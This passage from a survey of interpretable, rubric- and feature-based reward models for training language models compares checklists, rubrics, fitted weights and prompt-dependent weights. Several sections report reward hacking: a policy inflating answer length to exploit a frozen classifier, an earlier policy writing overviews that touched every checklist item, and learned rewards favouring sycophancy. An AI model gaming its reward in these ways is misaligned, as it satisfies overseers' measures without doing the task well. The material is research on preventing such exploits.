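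In one of their examples, the task is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. One response is correct, while the other starts in Spanish and breaks down into fragments of English and Chinese. The program passed both, and the judge gave both 100 when it had no checklist. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct response 95 and the other 0.

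In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Such an overview can touch on every item in a checklist. To fix this, the researchers added the same requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. Under this requirement, a response must directly address the request without off-topic material, in a tone that suits the context.

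For the main comparison, they sampled two responses to each prompt, chose a winner and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with DPO. The baselines also used DPO but chose the winner differently. Two of them used learned reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). The others used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without checklists, either to rate four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) or to give a single overall score.

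The first three benchmarks in the table test how well models follow detailed constraints. The last two measure win rates on general requests, corrected for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

| How the winner was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
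| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, single score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Training with checklists was the only method that improved on the starting model on every benchmark. It scored highest on all three constraint benchmarks, but Skywork scored highest on both general ones. On AlpacaEval, Skywork gained 5.3 points and checklists gained 0.9, so the paper's title is too strong.

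The constraint benchmarks suit checklists because they score a response on whether it meets a list of requirements. The gains are still real, since users do set requirements and learned reward models can neglect them. FollowBench includes open questions with an added condition on the content, such as a request to also consider inflation. The starting model met these conditions 60.0% of the time. Training with Skywork lowered this to 52.8%, and training with checklists raised it to 66.4%.

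The single-score judge is the closest control, because it uses the same model and nearly the same prompt. It made the policy worse on four of the five benchmarks. Splitting the judge's question into separate items turned those losses into gains.

Like Kim and Seo's formula, the checklists trained a policy better than their accuracy at picking the better of two responses would suggest. They picked correctly on 80.7% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. They were right on only 71.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that checklists are no substitute for safety training. The checklists also helped less when training started from the base model. In that case, training with them gave a FollowBench score of 51.7%, compared with 55.8% for imitating ordinary chatbot answers.

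Judging the responses took about 92 hours on eight H100 chips, while training the policy took about three. Averaging 5 scores per question instead of 25 cut the judging time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, although results on the harder constraints became less consistent.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues studied questions whose answers can be better or worse but can't be checked by a program. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each from a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

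Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining the criteria. Explicit aggregation is the weighted sum from the bicarbonate example. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric at once, including the importance labels, and rates the response from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but brittle, and leave the choice to the user.

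With explicit aggregation, a developer can trace Answer A's reward of 0.51 back to four verdicts and their weights. Implicit aggregation performs better, but it is only partly a feature-based reward because the developer can read the criteria but not how the judge combined them.

The main baseline was a judge giving one overall score without a rubric. Over this baseline, implicit aggregation raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a judge grades against criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The study had no learned reward model or DPO baseline, so its results favor rubrics over single-score judging but don't show how rubrics compare with preference data.

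A smaller experiment helps to explain the medical gains. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single score | 23.9% |
| Single score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

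Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and a rubric written from the reference answer helped more. Knowledge passed on from the stronger models that wrote the rubrics seems to explain only a small part of why they worked. In a similar experiment without reference answers, the score was 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics by a Qwen model of the same size as the policy.

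The test itself may explain more of the gain on HealthBench, which grades responses with rubrics and also supplied the training prompts. A model that has learned to cover many specific points would score well there even if patients found its answers no more useful. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is less impressive but easier to trust, because each question has a known correct answer.

The importance weights mattered little. Rubrics with every kind of criterion gave a score of 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing only the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, but keeping only the essential criteria cut it to 34.9%. In this setting, adding criteria would have helped more than adjusting their importance.

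### Who reads the criteria?

OpenAI's propositions and the medical rubrics are both written in plain sentences, but they give a designer very different kinds of control. OpenAI's researchers wrote a few dozen propositions once and applied them to every relevant prompt, so anyone can read the full list before training starts. Even the 329 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Anthropic's constitution would take about five and a half hours to read at one minute each.

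The medical dataset contains about 155,000 criteria, which would take around 2,600 hours to read at the same pace. A designer can read a sample of them and the prompt a model used to write them. But if a faulty criterion affects one question in a thousand, nobody is likely to notice it before the policy is trained on it.

How much a short, fixed list reduces helpfulness depends on the task. When Gunjal and colleagues used the same four criteria for every prompt (that the response be correct, complete, concise and useful), the resulting policy did worse than those trained with specific rubrics, because general criteria miss what a particular medical question requires. In the checklist study, though, the judge with four fixed qualities did about as well as the checklists on general chat, scoring 1.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and half a point lower on Arena-Hard. The checklists clearly won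 only on the constraint benchmarks. For everyday conversation, four criteria that a designer can remember may therefore work as well as a checklist generated for every prompt.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep one readable document while adapting the criteria to each prompt. Their "meta-rubric" sets out how the judge should write criteria, which concerns to put first and which failures never to excuse. The judge looks at how two responses differ and writes weighted criteria for that pair. It then compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to +2 if it is much better, and a program takes the weighted average. A designer can change all later criteria by editing the meta-rubric, without retraining the judge. Jia and colleagues report steady gains when this system replaces a learned reward model in reinforcement learning. The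 system still uses preference data, because an automated search improves the meta-rubric by keeping the edits that best match people's choices in about 2,000 comparisons.

Comparing responses on each criterion seems to work better than scoring them one at a time. *MatrixReward* (2026) builds its reward from such comparisons and averages 63.0 over four open-ended benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and WritingBench. A standard method that scores each response separately against its rubric averages 56.1. All the baselines also use rubrics, so these results don't show whether rubrics beat preference data.

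### The same preference data, with and without rubrics

The checklist study compared reward models that differed in size and training data as well as method. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) ran a better-controlled test, training two kinds of judge on the same 5,000 comparisons from one preference dataset. Both reason in writing before choosing the better of two responses, but only one receives a rubric.

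Rubrics written by the untrained base model barely helped a Qwen3-8B judge, raising its accuracy on 300 difficult response pairs only from 61.0% to 62.4%. Good rubrics raised it to 74.7%, while bad ones lowered it to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 had classed the rubrics as good or bad partly by how well they separated the preferred response from the other one, so a better rubric writer would probably achieve less than these figures suggest. Bad rubrics are still a serious risk for systems that generate thousands of criteria.

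Kawabata and Sugawara therefore used the comparisons to find out which rubrics help. The base model wrote 16 rubrics for each pair of responses, and they measured whether each rubric moved the judge towards the response marked as preferred in the dataset. They trained the rubric writer with DPO to produce helpful rubrics, and trained the judge to recognise misleading ones, which it then ignores. Finally, they used each judge to choose winners for DPO training of a policy.

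| Policy and judge | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, no further training | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judge without rubrics | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judge with rubrics | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 37.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge without rubrics | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge with rubrics | 40.9 | 74.6 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that rubrics can improve general helpfulness. Both judges learned from the same comparisons, the benchmarks cover general requests, and longer answers don't explain the AlpacaEval gains. The baseline is a learned reward model that writes out its reasoning, which is generally harder to beat than one that produces only a score. But the rubrics' advantage is under three points for the stronger policy, Qwen3-8B.

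*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a rubric writer and a judge on preference data, alternating between the two. In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. An older reward model chose a response about armed conflict. The new system's rubric began with a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the right response.

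Xu and colleagues trained the same model as the checklist study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their results can be roughly compared with Skywork's. One round of DPO with the rubric judge gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 42.5%, compared with 41.5% for Skywork, and a style-controlled Arena-Hard score of 59.5%, compared with 50.3%. On IFEval, the rubric judge's model scored 80.4%, compared with 78.6% for the checklists. Xu and colleagues copied the Skywork results from earlier work, so differences in the training setup may account for some of the gap. They ran a fairer test with reinforcement learning, comparing the rubric judge with RM-R1, a learned reward model that reasons before it chooses. The rubric judge gave an AlpacaEval score of 44.8%, compared with 42.7% for RM-R1.

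In both of these systems, the models still need preference data to learn which criteria to write and how to apply them. The rubrics also give a designer less to adjust than a weighted sum would, because the judge reads the criteria and picks a winner without using numerical weights.

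## What changes when the weights are fitted to data?

After choosing the features, designers still have to decide how much each one counts, and equal weights can go badly wrong. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that names the wrong capital of France yet outranks a correct one because it earns points for a heading and a friendly closing. Designers can guess better weights or fit them to data, using either people's choices between responses or examples of good answers. A few hundred comparisons are often enough, and fitted rewards have beaten neural reward models trained on the same data. But fitted weights are easy to misread, and policies can exploit them. In one experiment, a policy exploited a weight on length until its answers were almost three times as long as the examples.

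Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more for the prompt, then compute the weights that best agree with its answers. This method uses neither kind of data. Across six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did. However, they reflect the language model's priorities, so they can't correct a model whose priorities differ from its users'.

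### Learning weights from people's choices

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, showed how simple the fitting can be. Their language models are long obsolete, but newer systems still use much the same recipe. They wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factually correct, easy to read or repetitive. A language model answered each question in a separate prompt, on a scale from 1 to 10. They added length as a fourteenth feature, rescaled every feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and fitted the weights by logistic regression:

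$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(x,y_1) - f_k(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

Fitting the weights uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a weighted sum in place of the neural network's score. This method adjusts 14 parameters to predict people's choices, whereas training a reward model of the size used for comparison adjusts about three billion.

In one example, a user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One response correctly attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, while the other credits an invented painter from the late 18th century. The table combines the fitted weights with both responses' scores on five of the features.

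| Feature | Weight | Correct response | False response | Adds to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.91 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 2.59 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

On these features, the correct response scores 0.76 higher, which corresponds to a 68% chance that a person prefers it. The false response loses only 0.26 on factuality for the invented painter, and nothing on detail. A designer who finds this penalty too lenient can raise the factuality weight.

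To test robustness, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each reward on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to choose the best of up to 256 responses and checked whether the other copy gave similar scores. The scores of two learned reward models diverged as the number of responses grew, while those of two feature-based rewards stayed close. The feature-based rewards were already consistent when trained on only about 500 comparisons.

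The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' gold-model test. When Flan-T5, a small open model, scored the features, the rank correlation between the reward and the gold score was 0.93 on both Anthropic-HH and SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies. For a learned reward model built from the same Flan-T5 network, it was 0.67 on Anthropic-HH and 0.06 on SHP. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the correlations were 0.98 or higher, but the researchers could only afford to test it on the best of 16 responses, which is much weaker optimisation.

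In the final comparison, Anthropic's Claude 2 judged the response each reward scored highest out of 16 against a random response from the same 16.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate, Anthropic-HH | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Learned reward model, same data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Learned reward model, much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

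The second and third rows give the fairest test because they use the same network and the same comparisons. The features did clearly better on Anthropic-HH, but their lead on SHP is well within the margin of error. A learned reward model trained on much more data did best on Anthropic-HH.

The fitted weights explain only a small part of this advantage. When Flan-T5 answered one question, whether the response was helpful, the win rate on Anthropic-HH was 70.7%. Adding the other 13 features raised it by 3.5 points, about one standard error. Most of the gain therefore came from asking a general language model about the response instead of training it on a small set of comparisons.

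The weights also depended on the scorer. With the same questions and comparisons, readability had a weight of +0.184 for GPT-3.5 and −0.120 for Flan-T5. Helpfulness was the most important feature for GPT-3.5, at 0.246, but close to irrelevant for Flan-T5, at 0.037. This is probably because the features overlap. A response that is easy to understand is usually readable too, so the regression can divide the weight between them in many ways and predict people's choices almost equally well. The negative weight on readability means that readability predicted slightly worse responses once the other 13 features were accounted for, not that people dislike readable answers.

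Designers may not need to choose the features. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), an automatic method found features that predicted preferences about as well as the same number of features hand-picked by Go and colleagues. Larger sets of automatic features predicted preferences better.

### How many labels does it take?

Fitted weights can match or beat a general language model judge even with very few labels. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 100 human ratings per task. A language model proposes criteria for the task, a search adds suitable measures from a library of 48, and a regression weights the criteria and measures to match the ratings. On product descriptions that people had marked with a thumbs up or down, the result had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.27 for the same language model working from the original instructions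 to annotators. On the helpfulness of ordinary chat responses, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.33. A general judge already applies reasonable criteria for helpfulness in chat, so fitting adds less there.

The largest study of fitted weights is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 language models judged 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, the study found that judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They agreed less on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). But much of their disagreement over winners came from giving different weights to attributes they judged the same way.

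Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One benchmark inflated the average because differences in style revealed the answer. Without that benchmark, the gain was 4.0 points.

They compared refitting the weights with fine-tuning the judge itself. Refitting was more accurate for all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning was more accurate for three of the four with all the training data. Go and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Their features beat a learned reward model trained on the same 10,000 comparisons, but did worse on Anthropic-HH than one trained on far more. A weighted sum has few weights to fit, so it needs less data, but it can't capture anything its features leave out.

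Weights fitted to one dataset may not carry over to another. Preferred responses tended to be wordier in Nectar, the GPT-4-based dataset behind Kim and Seo's gold model, but less wordy in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark, so a weight on verbosity fitted to one could have the wrong sign for the other. The source of the labels also matters. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, fit their weights to rankings made by the model they are about to train.

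### Weights that change with the prompt

Even within one dataset, a fixed weight may suit some prompts better than others. Safety should count heavily when a user asks about poisons, and hardly at all when the user needs help with algebra. ArmoRM, one of the strongest open reward models of 2024, addresses this by choosing new weights for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it from an existing learned reward model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced its single output with 19 predicted ratings, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and code style, which they fitted to eight datasets of rated responses. A small neural network, the gating network, reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

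$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, \big[r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big],$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the weight of rating $r_k$ for prompt $x$. The second term corrects for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and a gating network that can't produce negative weights has no way to cancel this. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

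ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It improved most on reasoning, from 86.4% to 97.3%, and on hard chat pairs, from 65.1% to 76.8%. The 19 ratings may not explain all of the improvement, because ArmoRM also learned from additional datasets. But as a guide for training in the checklist study, it improved general chat less than the larger Skywork model did.

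The prompt-dependent weights make ArmoRM much harder to interpret. Its documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, uses the example prompt "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" The three largest weights in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. We can see these weights, but not why a list of synonyms should be rewarded for code complexity. Perhaps the code-complexity rating measures something useful in ordinary text, in which case its name is misleading.

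A designer also can't check a single list of weights, because each prompt has its own. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can average ArmoRM's 19 ratings for a rough analysis, but it treats them separately for detailed work because any single summary would mislead. Changing the weight on safety for every prompt would require retraining the gating network or overriding its output.

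Named ratings may still be useful even if nobody reads them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trained one network to predict preferences and five ratings together. Optimising a policy against an ordinary single-score model raised only its complexity and verbosity ratings, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the jointly trained network as the reward, all five ratings rose. That network also supplied the ratings, which biases the comparison in its favour, but a separate gold model scored the responses as improved too.

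In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt-dependent weights but tried to make the features more trustworthy. Their concept-bottleneck reward model first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes the reward from those predictions alone. They objected that ArmoRM includes near-duplicate ratings from different datasets, starts from a network already trained on preference data, and has no check on the accuracy of its individual ratings. Their model uses ten concepts, and GPT-4o labelled which of two responses was better on each. Because labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, an algorithm selects the labels it estimates to be most informative. The concept predictions improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. The researchers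 didn't train a policy with the reward model, so its effect on helpfulness is unknown.

### Learning weights from examples of good answers

Preference data requires at least two responses and a choice between them. Demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, are often easier to get, and developers already use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a method called PARED to extract a readable reward from demonstrations. PARED fits the weights of a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own responses, then rewards the policy for responses that the classifier classifies as demonstrations.

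The classifier uses only eight features of each response. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness, which another model, Gemma-3-27B, rates from 1 to 10. It is told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, so it gives a refusal a 1 or 2 for helpfulness even when refusing is right. Five are the shares of the response devoted to five topics, which a statistical method finds by grouping words that occur together. The last is the response's length in tokens, divided by 2,048. The topics have no names, so only three of the eight features have a plain meaning.

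PARED also uses the square of every feature and the product of every pair, which makes 44 terms in all. The products allow harmlessness, for example, to count for more in a long response than in a short one. A logistic classifier turns the weighted sum of these terms into $D$, the probability that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log D(x,y).$$

A response with a 10% chance of being a demonstration gets a reward of −2.30, one with a 50% chance gets −0.69, and one with a 90% chance gets −0.11. The reward therefore rises steeply as a response clearly unlike the demonstrations becomes more like them, then levels off as the resemblance grows.

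In the standard version, the researchers refit the classifier's weights each time the policy produces a new batch of responses, giving half the influence to the original data and half to recent responses and their matching demonstrations. If the policy becomes wordier than the demonstrations, the refitted classifier can penalize length. Once the responses and demonstrations have the same average for every feature, square and product, the best classifier has weights of zero and gives every response a 50% chance of being a demonstration.

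In Go and colleagues' regression, a weight shows how well a feature predicts people's choices, whereas in PARED it shows how the demonstrations still differ from the policy's responses. A weight of zero on harmlessness in PARED could therefore mean either that harmlessness doesn't matter or that the policy is already as harmless as the demonstrations.

### Results on two small models

The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children aged about 9 to 13. GPT-5.1 had instructions to refuse anything risky when writing for children. Each audience had its own classifier, but a single policy served both, and a label in the prompt indicated the audience.

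Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with three other training methods. SFT imitates the demonstrations. DPO treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a saved response from the policy as the rejected one. "Direct reward" maximises the average of Gemma-3-27B's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without fitting any weights. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in training, preferred each policy's responses to the original model's. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where its two verdicts differed.

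| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, from the original model | Qwen2.5-3B, after SFT | Gemma 3 4B, from the original model | Gemma 3 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | | 50.1% | |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED alone did worse than SFT, but applying it after SFT raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, with gains for both adults and children. Counting each omitted pair as half a win would lower these figures to 73.9% and 81.3%, leaving the gap about the same. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that SFT had not captured.

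PARED's lead over DPO is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap. The DPO baseline may also be weak. It trained for only 250 steps, compared with 1,250 for PARED, and it seems to have changed the policy very little when training started from the original model. For Gemma, the rejected responses came from Qwen rather than from the policy being trained.

Direct reward lowered the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. Direct reward uses the same formula for adults and children, so it can't learn from the demonstrations that children's questions call for more refusals. This can explain only part of the drop, since the win rate also fell for adults.

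On Gemma, direct reward beat PARED by 75.9% to 61.8% after SFT and by 68.4% to 51.7% from the original model. Gemma probably had less to gain from the demonstrations, since SFT on them did not improve it. If so, rewarding the policy for resembling the demonstrations would help little, while rewarding it for high ratings could make it better than them. PARED also had trouble making Gemma resemble the demonstrations. From the original model, the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations fell by about 69% for Qwen but only 10% for Gemma.

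Even for Qwen, closer imitation can't fully explain the improvement. In the run that reached 85.8%, the policy improved during training according to the judge, while the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations grew from 0.008 to 0.024.

PARED looks more useful when demonstrations are scarce. With 500 demonstrations, SFT gave Qwen a win rate of 57.9%, while PARED reached 64.6% starting from the original model and 65.5% starting after SFT. PARED also beat SFT on another set of prompts, UltraFeedback, with 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, reaching 71.7% from the original model compared with 56.1% for SFT.

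Using the reward only to select responses helped less. When the classifier chose the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, its choice beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. Yet it ranked a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS response in 87.5% of cases. That figure fell to 67.6% when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one without. The classifier had probably learned in large part to recognise GPT-5.1's writing, which is little help in choosing between 16 responses from another model.

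All of these win rates come from a single judge and have no correction for length. The confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and both policies are small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The policies imitated other language models, not people. The study also has no baseline with a reward model trained on human preferences, so it can't show whether PARED could replace one.

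### How a policy exploited the weight on length

Some researchers had expected small, readable rewards to be difficult to exploit. One of Go's co-authors wrote in the LessWrong post *compositional preference models for aligning lms* that it is "really hard to reward-hack with only 13 parameters at hand". PARED's classifier has 44 weights for each audience, but Qwen learned to exploit them when the researchers stopped refitting the classifier.

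For this experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, before training, and then froze it. Length had a positive weight for both audiences (+2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children), as did squared length (+2.75 and +0.88). The product of length and harmlessness also had a positive weight, but the product of length and helpfulness had a negative one, so longer responses gained less if they were very helpful.

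The combined effect was still large. Suppose a response for an adult is rated 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. If it grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens and its ratings stay the same, these weights multiply the odds that it is a demonstration by about 16, ignoring the terms that multiply length by topic. If the odds start out even, its reward rises from −0.69 to −0.06.

Training started from the fine-tuned Qwen model and raised its average response length from 574 tokens, already slightly above the demonstrations' average of 532, to 1,480. By the end, the frozen classifier ranked a random demonstration above a random policy response only 7.6% of the time, so it usually scored the policy's responses as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. The policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, about 21 points lower than the fine-tuned model's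 before this training.

Refitting the classifier during training prevented most of this. Responses averaged 648 tokens at the end, and the classifier could barely distinguish them from the demonstrations. The win rate was 85.8%, and the judge preferred this policy to the one trained with the frozen reward 84.2% of the time. Even with a frozen reward, responses didn't grow comparably longer when training started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, so whether the policy exploited the weights also depended on the starting model.

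The researchers also tried removing length from the features. The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model.

| Features | Starting point | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Without the length feature, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one. When training started from the original model, both did considerably better than with length, although the researchers judged the two sets of policies in separate batches. In this case, a designer who noticed the large positive weights on length before training could have deleted the feature and got nearly the same result as constant refitting. The reward would also have kept one fixed set of weights, which is easier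 to inspect than a set that changes with every batch.

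## Does changing one weight change only the behaviour it names?

With a feature-based reward, a designer should be able to make a model less sycophantic by changing one weight. Gaebler and colleagues tested this in 2026 by turning Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a weighted rubric and training three open models with different weights. The targeted behaviours changed as intended, and the other behaviours they measured mostly stayed the same, although a higher weight on helpfulness also led to more harmful answers. The rubric also avoided most of a gender bias that learned reward models picked up from biased labels. But these models were trained only to imitate responses selected from prepared sets. In another experiment, where a model learned from its own responses, a penalty on length made it less accurate.

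### From a constitution to 89 features

Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the rubric by splitting the constitution into sections and giving each one to a sub-agent, which looked for specific behaviours that the document encourages or discourages. Each of the 329 items has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with every level described, and notes for the grader. For example, one item covers clever arguments for crossing a line that Claude must never cross. A response scores 0 if it refuses to cross the line, even if it admits the argument is interesting. It scores 1 if it wavers and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

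The researchers had four requirements for the rubric. Coverage means the items together represent the behaviours in the constitution, and coherence means each item measures only one behaviour. Monotonicity means more of the behaviour is always better or always worse, since a weight can't make a middle value score highest. Judgeability means a grader can score the item from the information available.

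The researchers replaced an early item on political balance because it combined opposing directions. One new item measures how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments, and the other does the same for right-leaning arguments. Together they can distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither. The researchers dropped deliberate underperformance altogether, because a single response doesn't show how well the model could have done.

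GPT-5.4-mini then graded the same Anthropic-HH responses repeatedly, and editing agents rewrote the items it scored inconsistently. The researchers also checked whether each revision kept the average difference between the responses people had preferred and rejected in the same direction. Human preferences therefore somewhat influenced the rubric's wording, but not its weights.

Many features rarely distinguished one response from another in the experiments. The researchers kept only the features whose scores varied at least as much as a yes/no feature that appears in 10% of responses, plus every feature they planned to reweight. This left 89 features, and the other 240 had no effect on training.

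### Fitting the baseline weights

The policies were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Before training, each model graded a set of candidate responses on the 89 features, using worked examples from Claude Opus 4.8 as a guide. Each model also ranked the candidates, with the full constitution in its prompt, by repeatedly picking the remaining response that best followed the principles.

The researchers fitted the weights to about 800 such rankings per model, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. If $S$ is the set of responses still to be ranked, the probability of picking response $i$ next is

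$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{R(x,y_j)}},$$

where $R$ is the weighted sum of the 89 features. The baseline weights therefore describe how each model applied the constitution, not what people prefer. As a check, the researchers compared the resulting rankings with those of five learned reward models. On harmful requests, the Gemma and Qwen rewards agreed with the learned models about as well as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was generally lower on other tasks. Close agreement isn't necessarily desirable, though, since learned reward models can favour sycophancy.

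Using one model as both grader and trainee is a weakness, because any blind spot in its grading affects its training data. The final tests are more independent, because GPT-5.6 Luna judged political lean, helpfulness and harm, and the tests for sycophancy and gender bias used ratings and choices that needed no judge.

### Turning up a weight

To steer a policy, the researchers added terms to the baseline reward $R_0$:

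$$R' = R_0 + \frac{b_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}\,(f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{left}}) + b_{\text{help}}\,\sigma_{\text{harm}} \sum_{k \in H} f_k.$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the baseline reward among the candidates for political questions and harmful requests. They keep a given setting roughly comparable across models. $H$ contains four helpfulness items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. The researchers' "weight" is therefore a small group of weights that move together.

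The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the candidate response with the highest reward for each training prompt. Harmful requests had four candidates: two responses from an existing dataset, a toned-down version of the more harmful one, and a refusal. The table uses invented scores, with rewards in units of $\sigma_{\text{harm}}$.

| Candidate | Baseline reward | Helpfulness total | $b_{\text{help}}=0.25$ | $b_{\text{help}}=0.5$ | $b_{\text{help}}=1$ |
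|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | **1.20** | 1 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| Toned-down response | 0.90 | 3 | **1.65** | 2.40 | 3.90 |
| Safer dataset response | 0.50 | 4 | 1.50 | **2.50** | 4.50 |
| Harmful dataset response | −1.00 | 6 | 0.50 | 2.00 | **5.00** |

Each increase moves the choice (in bold) one row down, until the policy learns from the harmful response. No weight on harm has changed, but the bonus for helpfulness now exceeds the penalty.

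The method can only choose among the responses it is given. Sampling a model repeatedly produced little variation, so the researchers prompted for candidates that differed in the behaviour they wanted to steer. For feedback on a poem, they asked for five responses, each justifying a different rating from 1 to 5. Steering another behaviour would require candidates that differ in that behaviour.

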